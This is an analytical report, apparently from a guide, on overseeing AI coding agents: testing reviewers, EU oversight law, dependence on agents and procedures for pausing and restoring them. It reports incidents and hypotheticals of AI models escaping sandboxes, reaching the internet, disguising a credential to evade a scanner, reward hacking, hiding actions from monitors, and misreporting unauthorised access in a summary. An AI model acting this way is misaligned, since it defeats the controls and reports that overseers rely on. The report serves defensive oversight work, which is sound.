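1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 0.14

The true rate could therefore be from about 56% to 84%. If it fell from 70% to 50% between one quarter and the next, a standard statistical test would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. After a year the company would have 160 results and a margin of error of about 7 points, but by then a fall early in the year might have let through more than 100 extra defects.

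A margin of 5 points would take about 320 planted errors, or 25 a week for a quarter, which is more than the 20 the agent makes itself. Bainbridge considers it a mistake to increase a system's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the system. The company can limit this loss of trust by planting only a few errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones were tests. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, but not when to expect them.

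The planted errors, like the planted tests of the monitor, have to resemble real ones, so the company should copy defects that got past review before, including some that broke unusual billing rules. It also needs a reliable way to stop a planted defect from reaching customers when a reviewer approves it. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the text that testers saw. The software company could have its release system reject any change on a secret list of planted defects.

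Forty errors among eight reviewers is five each, far too few to rank the reviewers. Punishing reviewers for their results would also encourage them to warn each other about the tests. The company would do better to use the results to compare conditions, such as short and long review sessions, once it has enough of them.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those used to select job applicants, assess people's credit or control critical infrastructure. A coding agent that works on ordinary billing software would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the company's job applicants would.

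Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

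Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

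These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

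Requiring overseers to have authority is a good answer to the double bind Woods described. The Act's answer to automation bias is weaker, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. There is little reason to think awareness is enough if, as Parasuraman and Manzey report, experts are as susceptible as novices and simple training does not solve the problem. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, so a company could appoint trained reviewers with full authority and still not know whether they notice anything. A deployer that wants to show its oversight works should keep the results of its planted tests along with its training records.

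## Preventing dependence on the system from weakening oversight

The software company's head of security can suspend the coding agent at any hour. That authority is much less useful if the company can't send invoices without the agent, because whoever suspends it will be held responsible for the missing invoices.

### How dependence forms

A company can come to depend on an agent without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the coding agent starts with 100 small changes a week and reaches 1,000 within a year. Managers plan releases around the higher number. Two programmers who know the billing system leave, and the company doesn't replace them because the agent does their work. The remaining programmers get less practice at writing code. The support team builds a tool that uses the agent to explain error messages, and another team has the agent prepare test data every night.

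Each of these steps saves money. But switching off the agent would now also stop things that its supervisors may never have heard of.

### Why stopping needs stronger evidence

Suppose an alert gives the supervisors reason to think the agent has a 10% chance of causing a $2 million incident this week, and that pausing the agent for the week would prevent it. The expected loss from not pausing is $200,000.

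If programmers can handle the urgent work and the rest can wait, the pause costs $44,000, the agent's usual weekly value, and is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above 2.2%. If the pause would also hold up invoices and cost $300,000 in total, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 15%. The same alert can therefore justify a pause at a company with a fallback but not at one without, even though the agent is equally dangerous at both.

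The second company's supervisors may be reasoning correctly when they keep the agent running. The company made its mistake earlier, when it let a pause become so disruptive. The supervisors' judgement will probably suffer too, because people who stand to lose a week's work have a reason to doubt the alert and ask for one more test, and the incident may happen while they wait for proof.

### What the share of AI-written code measures

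In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools, and "merged" and "new" code may differ.

The figures are a reasonable measure of exposure, or how much work a stoppage could affect. Neither proves dependence, because they don't show how much of the code people could write themselves, how long that would take, or whether another model could do it. Suppose the software company's programmers write 250 changes a week and the agent writes 1,000. The agent's share is 80%, the same as Claude's at Anthropic. But if only 60 of its changes are urgent and programmers can write those, the company could manage without it for a week. A company whose agent writes 20% of the changes could be in more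 trouble if that 20% included the whole billing system and nobody else understood it.

### When the agent helps to run its own checks

Dependence is most dangerous when the agent also builds or runs the tools that check it. For example, the coding agent might maintain the program that sends its logs to the monitor. While tidying the code, it stops sending the log entries for refused permissions because they look like clutter. The monitor then raises fewer alerts, even though the agent behaves as before. The agent could do this by mistake, and one that works around restrictions could do it deliberately.

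Switching off the agent may also switch off its monitor. If both run on the same model from the same supplier, suspending the supplier's account leaves the company's other agents unmonitored.

Avoiding AI checks entirely is unrealistic at a large scale. When Anthropic searched for break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. Reading them at a minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. But people can keep control of a small core of the oversight system. At the software company, the security team should own the code that collects the logs, runs the monitor and suspends the agent, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. The team should also check that it can suspend the agent and read its logs without the agent's help.

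### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered the removal of Claude from its systems. The dispute was over terms of use, not reliability. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The case still shows how long a large organisation can take to replace an AI system its staff rely on.

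Reliability came into the legal argument indirectly. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that an appeals court accepted that the Department of War could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

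The Pentagon seems to have discovered its dependence on Anthropic by accident. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked the defence software company Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next raid. Fortune (2026) reported that he described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders saw that they might depend on one provider and have no alternative. A planned test could have shown them this before any dispute began.

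On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. The formal finding that Claude was a supply chain risk came on 3 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

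### What made Claude hard to remove

Officials had expected Anthropic's products to be difficult to replace. In February, one of them said that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government uses, which would complicate an abrupt switch, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). In March, the department's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

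A Reuters investigation that Air Force Times republished describes the obstacles to replacing Claude. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Developers would lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. In some cases staff went back to doing that work by hand in Excel. The head of one government contractor said certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months.

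Some staff also resisted. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. A supervisor who orders an agent's removal should expect both kinds of delay, especially from people who think the order is a mistake.

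Contractors also had less visible work to do in their supply chains. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, said most vendors would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. A contractor might not know, for example, whether its software included open-source code from Anthropic.

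The department allowed exemptions only for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only the chief information officer could approve it. The rule is sensible in an emergency, but it favours units that never prepared an alternative. The software company could have the same problem if it exempts any team that can't work without the agent. Each exemption should expire on a fixed date, by which the team must have a fallback.

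### How long the removal took

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models, and the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to finish the move by the end of the month.

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that several people familiar with the matter told the BBC Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. They described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Michael had a reason to make the change look easy, and the BBC's sources are mostly anonymous. Even by his figures, a tenth of the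 classified work remained after the deadline.

If the October statement is correct, the removal therefore took a little over seven months from the president's order, much less than the 12 to 18 months the contractor had suggested. That period doesn't measure the technical work alone, because some staff were waiting for a settlement and the department never explained the delay. The department also had other suppliers. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. There is less evidence on cost. Reuters' sources describe lost productivity and rebuilt software, but no public total exists.

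The legal dispute continues. In August a judge in California struck down the department's designation under one of the two laws it had used. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

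*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael has said Anthropic's return is off the table. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also ruled out supply chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer was narrower than the October statement, which covered all use.

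The department called Claude an "unacceptable" risk, then kept using it in a war for months. If it had instead discovered that Claude was misreporting intelligence, removing Claude would have been just as hard but much more urgent. Analysts would have had to either rely on reports they couldn't trust or use a spreadsheet.

Michael has called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" from the order because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work. This was the company's own prediction, but its reason is plausible.

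### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers can also lose a model with almost no time to prepare. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company disabled both models for all customers. Harris and Cho report that the department lifted the restriction on 30 June and Anthropic restored access.

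This suspension is weak evidence about how well companies cope with losing a model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have reorganised their work around it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The same suspension a year later could have been far more disruptive. Still, what happened does show that an exit plan shouldn't assume that there will be six months' notice or that the model's own behaviour will be the reason for leaving.

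### Testing a week without the agent

The software company should start by naming everything that would stop if the agent were off for a week. Asking each team is a good first step, but teams forget automated jobs, so the company should also check which programs use the agent's accounts. The list might look like this:

| What relies on the agent | After a week without it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
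| New features | They arrive a week late | Let them wait |
| About 60 urgent fixes a week | Customers meet known faults | Programmers write them |
| The support team's error-message tool | Replies take longer | A written guide |
| Nightly test data | Automated tests stop | A saved set of invented records |
| The monitor, if the supplier's account is off too | Other agents run unmonitored | A monitor from another supplier |

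The company should then run the test for an afternoon, then a day, then a full week. It should cancel the agent's credentials rather than ask people not to use it, because people will make exceptions for themselves. They may also turn to private accounts. One US official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because the government's platform did not let users build agents.

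Before the test, the company should agree who can end it early and for what reasons. During the test, somebody should record what stopped, how long it took anyone to notice, and how people got the work done. A test run in a quiet mid-month week will miss the monthly invoices, so those need a separate test.

A full-week test costs the company up to about $44,000 if the fallbacks work, and a test lasting one working day costs about a fifth of that. The company could run a one-day test every quarter and a full-week test once a year. If the number of urgent jobs that nobody can do without the agent rises between tests, the company should deal with those jobs before giving the agent any new kinds of work.

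### People and a second supplier

If the company switches off the agent, its reviewers get back the 333 hours a week they spend on the agent's changes. In that time they could complete about 250 changes of their own, at an hour each plus 20 minutes for a colleague's review. That is only a quarter of the agent's output, but more than four times the number of urgent fixes. The reviewers can do this only if they can still write code, which is another reason for them to keep practising.

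The company could also keep a second agent from another supplier. Suppose the subscription, separate permissions and regular testing cost $2,000 a week, or $104,000 a year. If the second agent reduces the cost of a week's stoppage from $300,000 to $44,000, it saves $256,000 each time, so it pays for itself if such stoppages happen more often than about once every two and a half years. Having a backup also makes the supervisors more willing to act on a weak but worrying alert, which could be worth more than the savings during an outage.

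But if people can already cover the urgent work, most of that $256,000 disappears. A small company may do better to spend the money on a programmer who understands the billing system. A second agent also needs access to the company's code, so the supervisors have another set of permissions to control.

Supervisors will know little about a backup agent that only runs in emergencies. The company could give it 50 changes a week, with the same review as the main agent's. After a year without a serious incident, supervisors could use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on its serious incident rate of about one in 870 changes. That bound is too high for much confidence, but it is better than having no record when the main agent fails.

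A second supplier protects well against a legal dispute or an outage at the first, but less well against faults that many models share. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, for example, broke into real organisations' systems during tests. If the company suspends its agent for getting around restrictions, immediately moving all the work to another model could repeat the problem. The replacement should have narrower access at first, and people should do the riskiest work.

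### Exit plans and the EU's rules for finance

An exit plan covers leaving a supplier for good, whereas a fallback only has to get the company through an interruption. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support "critical or important functions". A bank that relied on an outside company's AI agent to run its payment systems would probably need one.

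Article 28 requires the firm to be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data securely to another supplier or back in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must cover a decline in the supplier's quality as well as outright failure, so the duty is relevant to an agent whose record is getting worse.

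Article 30 also requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves off it. Article 29 requires the firm to consider, before it signs, whether it could easily replace the supplier. This is the best time to ask, because nobody has yet built anything that depends on the service.

DORA doesn't apply directly to most software companies, but the coding agent's owner could write a similar plan in a few pages. The plan should list the replacement, the people who would make the change, the time they need, and where the company keeps its own copies of the agent's instructions, test cases and logs. Tools built around the agent should connect to its model through one shared piece of software, so that programmers can replace the model in one place. The replacement will still need testing, because instructions that work well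 with one model may work badly with another.

A transition period in a contract is of little use if a government orders the supplier to cut off access, as Fable 5's customers found. The plan should therefore include a version for losing the agent overnight, and the company should use that version for its switch-off tests.

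## Pausing the system after a failure and restoring it

A company that has practised working for a week without its coding agent can stop the agent when something goes wrong and manage without it. Suppose the supplier has replaced the agent's model. In the new version's 500th session, the agent uses a programmer's access token to open a locked billing file and leaves this out of its summary. The engineer on duty switches the agent off. Nothing has leaked, but programmers are waiting for their changes, and by the afternoon somebody will ask when the agent will be switched back on.

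The company can answer more sensibly if it settled the procedure beforehand:

1. Before the agent starts work, write down what will stop it, such as using a credential nobody gave it, changing live data without approval, or misreporting what it did.
2. Let whoever is on duty order the stop without asking permission.
3. Copy the logs, the agent's files and its settings before anyone repairs anything.
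4. Tell the people and organisations that the agent harmed or may have harmed.
5. Search earlier sessions, and other agents, for similar cases.
6. Fix the cause, or remove the access that made the failure possible.
7. Recreate the original failure and see whether the agent repeats it.
8. Return the agent to a small amount of low-risk work, with a monitor on every session.
9. Widen its work in stages, after a number of clean sessions chosen in advance.

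The last two steps loosen a restriction, so the engineering manager and the head of security must both agree to them.

### Making sure the stop works

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face break-in, sets a rule for pausing the company's own research. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it calls for a pause when the teams are unsure whether an alert is real.

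A month later, on 20 September, the automatic stop failed after a research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The staff may have assumed that a run was allowed to continue if the automatic system had not stopped it. The software company should tell its on-duty engineers to order the stop themselves, whatever the automatic system has done.

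OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research systems, which it describes in *Control Room*. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before the model produces more output. After someone orders a stop, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds, even if the job's program ignores the order. Model output also stops if Control Room breaks down.

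The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job, so a faster switch would not have settled the confusion in September. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. The article also notes that the underlying program may keep running after the model has stopped. At the software company, a deletion the agent had already started could also continue. The engineer's switch should therefore cut off the model, cancel the agent's accounts and end its running commands. The company can test this every month by starting a harmless session and timing how long it takes to stop.

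### While the agent is off

Repairing a system can easily destroy evidence of what went wrong. In early July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations used an improvised message board to tell each other how to reach the internet. By 4 July they had caused an outage in a shared software store. OpenAI says its security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. The evaluations then resumed, and the Hugging Face break-in followed later that month. The team had closed the holes it knew about, but the agents still tended to look for new ones.

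The software company should first copy everything, including files the agent created, and then cancel the programmer's token. It should search for any session in which an agent used a credential that wasn't its own, including sessions with the previous version of the model, because the company may have missed the same behaviour there.

Those affected by a failure need enough detail to check their own systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A notice should give the dates, the accounts the agent used and what it did, since an organisation that noticed nothing at the time won't otherwise know where to look.

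Sometimes the quickest fix is to go back to an earlier version. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to show signs of reward hacking (earning a reward in training without doing the task). For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one. Anthropic resumed training from a point before the model had learned this behavior and changed the training environments so that it would not learn it again. The software company can't retrain its supplier's model, but it may be able to return to the previous version, which at least has its own record.

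### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how OpenAI paused and restored a model it used internally, which could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had a strong reason to keep using the model, because it had announced in about May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

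The persistence that helped the model solve problems also caused trouble. Earlier models usually gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. The conflicting instructions may explain why it tried to publish, but they don't excuse getting around the sandbox. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the new technique and used it in their own.

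In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. It stated this purpose to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session.

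When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines it and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. The coding agent's supervisors should also send serious alerts to the security engineer.

OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

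Replaying past failures before restoring the model is much better than restoring it because a few weeks had passed, but the evidence that the safeguards work is thin. OpenAI describes its replay set as small and doesn't say how many cases it contained. If a company replayed 20 past failures and its safeguards stopped all 20, they could still miss about 14% of such failures. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop all of the failures it replayed. The model also did not always attempt the same misconduct when a case was replayed, and a replay in which it behaves well provides little evidence of whether the monitor works.

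OpenAI also judged the results itself, and some of its "low-severity" examples are debatable. In one, the model explored its user's computing resources without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. Neither seems to have done much damage, but the second was harmless only by luck, and the software company would want to log both as breaches.

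OpenAI had also repaired only part of its oversight. The day after it published this account, it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during cybersecurity evaluations without real-time monitoring. OpenAI later said its monitoring had focused on internal use and its most advanced training runs and had not covered all work with tools. The search for similar cases should therefore include other places where the same kind of failure could happen, although the break-in doesn't show that the new safeguards failed where OpenAI had installed them.

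### How many clean sessions to require

The software company's agent broke its restriction once in 500 sessions. Completing the next 500 without a breach would be weak evidence that it had improved, because an agent that still failed at the old rate would have about a 37% chance of doing the same. By the rule of three, the company needs about 1,500 sessions without a breach before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 1 in 500.

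This takes a week and a half at 1,000 sessions a week, or 15 weeks at 100 a week, which is a reasonable pace for a limited return. If a second breach occurs in that period, the supervisors should stop the agent again. If they instead extend the count until it looks good enough, the 95% figure is no longer valid.

The calculation assumes that the new sessions resemble the old ones, but a limited return is meant to give the agent safer work. If the agent now only corrects spelling on web pages, it may never encounter a locked file, and its 1,500 clean sessions will be almost no evidence of what it would do if it did. If the monitor would notice only half of all breaches, the company needs 3,000 sessions instead of 1,500.

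A single failure also gives a poor estimate of the original rate. Suppose the true rate was always 1 in 5,000 and the company was unlucky. It would have a 74% chance of seeing 1,500 clean sessions even if the repair did nothing. Those 1,500 sessions would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 500. Showing that it is below 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 clean sessions, or 15 weeks at full use.

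Replays can provide evidence much faster. The company could build a sandbox with an invented billing file, refuse the agent a permission, and leave a harmless token where the agent might find it. Suppose the agent used the token in 40% of replays before the repair. If the repair made no difference, the chance of the agent not using the token in six replays in a row would be 0.6⁶, or just under 5%.

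Six replays are a minimum, and they test only one situation. The agent may have learned to avoid that token but still use another, or it may recognise the test. The company should vary the file, the credential and the wording, and withhold some of the variations from whoever is designing the fix. It needs the replays to check whether the fix works, and the clean sessions to check whether the agent fails in some other way.

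### Three pauses compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused parts of their research and testing, with different triggers and conditions for return:

| | Anthropic's April freeze | Anthropic's summer pauses | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Faulty training environments were outpacing staff's ability to fix them, and some training had graded models' reasoning by accident | Unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests | A model in training reached an outside chatbot |
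| Scope | All changes to environments used in training | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Training of the most capable models, and evaluation and internal use of them with tools |
| Length | About a month | Brief for internal evaluations, several weeks for training | 11 days |
| Conditions for return | A new certification for each repaired environment | Real-time blocking, better isolation, and new rules for outside testers | Repairs after simulated attacks, and no live internet access |
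| Who verified them | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a METR review still at the planning stage | OpenAI |

Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest conditions. Reviewers made some mistakes, but it was possible to count how many of the flagged environments (more than 10% of those in use) had passed the new certification.

Anthropic also has some evidence that this work mattered. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments with known opportunities for cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that faulty environments can do harm, but not how much harm the April freeze prevented. A training run with many sound environments and a few faulty ones might have produced a much milder result.

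In the summer, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who run cybersecurity evaluations also had to agree to new practices. For example, before an evaluation they should have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for workarounds when it isn't.

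By 31 August the cybersecurity evaluations and most of the training were running again. Some high-risk training environments stayed off until a person could review them or an updated classifier was ready. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic was still investigating and had not yet established, for instance, whether its models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

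A company doesn't always need a full explanation of a failure before it restarts the system. If the model's sandbox has no route to the internet, that limit holds whether the model was confused or reckless. But a restart without a full explanation should depend on limits like that, not on the hope that the model will behave better. In October, after finding further incidents, Anthropic temporarily removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations, according to an Indian news report, Madhyamam's *ഇന്റർനെറ്റില്ലാതെ എ.ഐ പരിശീലനം!*.

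OpenAI chose a similar limit after its September pause. Since July it had reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. During the pause it had teams of its own AI agents attack these defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

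OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed on 1 October. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. That does not mean there was no route. The number of weaknesses also suggests that some remain, which is a good reason for the models to practise on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify restoring wider access.

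### The objection that companies end their own pauses too soon

The main objection to these pauses is that they are short and that the company that benefits from restarting decides when to end them. In August OpenAI revealed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Greenberg asked in *OpenAI Pauses AI Training Following Security Breaches* whether two weeks would be enough. The escape on 20 September suggests that it wasn't, at least for containment.

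The September restart is open to the same criticism. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI called that standard "aspirational". The company resumed training three days later. It says it now includes simulated attacks in the safety cases it uses for these decisions, but it still makes the decisions itself.

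OpenAI replies that it has not simply gone back to normal, and that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In August it restarted work one job at a time and left a significant number of jobs paused. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before each new stage of development or use. The company accepts that this slows releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

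Anthropic similarly says it has put safety ahead of speed, but it supports an industry-wide way of slowing development that others could verify. Anthropic thereby partly concedes the objection, because a company whose rivals are still training has a reason to end its own pause early.

The companies are right that length is a poor measure of a pause. Eleven days of determined attacks on a sandbox can reveal more than two months without testing. But high costs don't show that a repair worked. If the conditions for return matter more than the length of the pause, someone who doesn't gain from the restart should check that the company has met them.

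On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

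On 16 November, more than six weeks after training resumed, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert oversight during internal use and whether the company would detect such attempts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The assessors could still make the next restart more credible if OpenAI asks them to check beforehand that its conditions for restarting have been met.

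The software company can add this to its own procedure for much less money. Its auditor could watch the replays, recount the clean sessions from the raw logs, and sign off before the agent returns to billing work. If these checks delay the agent's full return by two working days, the delay costs the company at most about $17,600.
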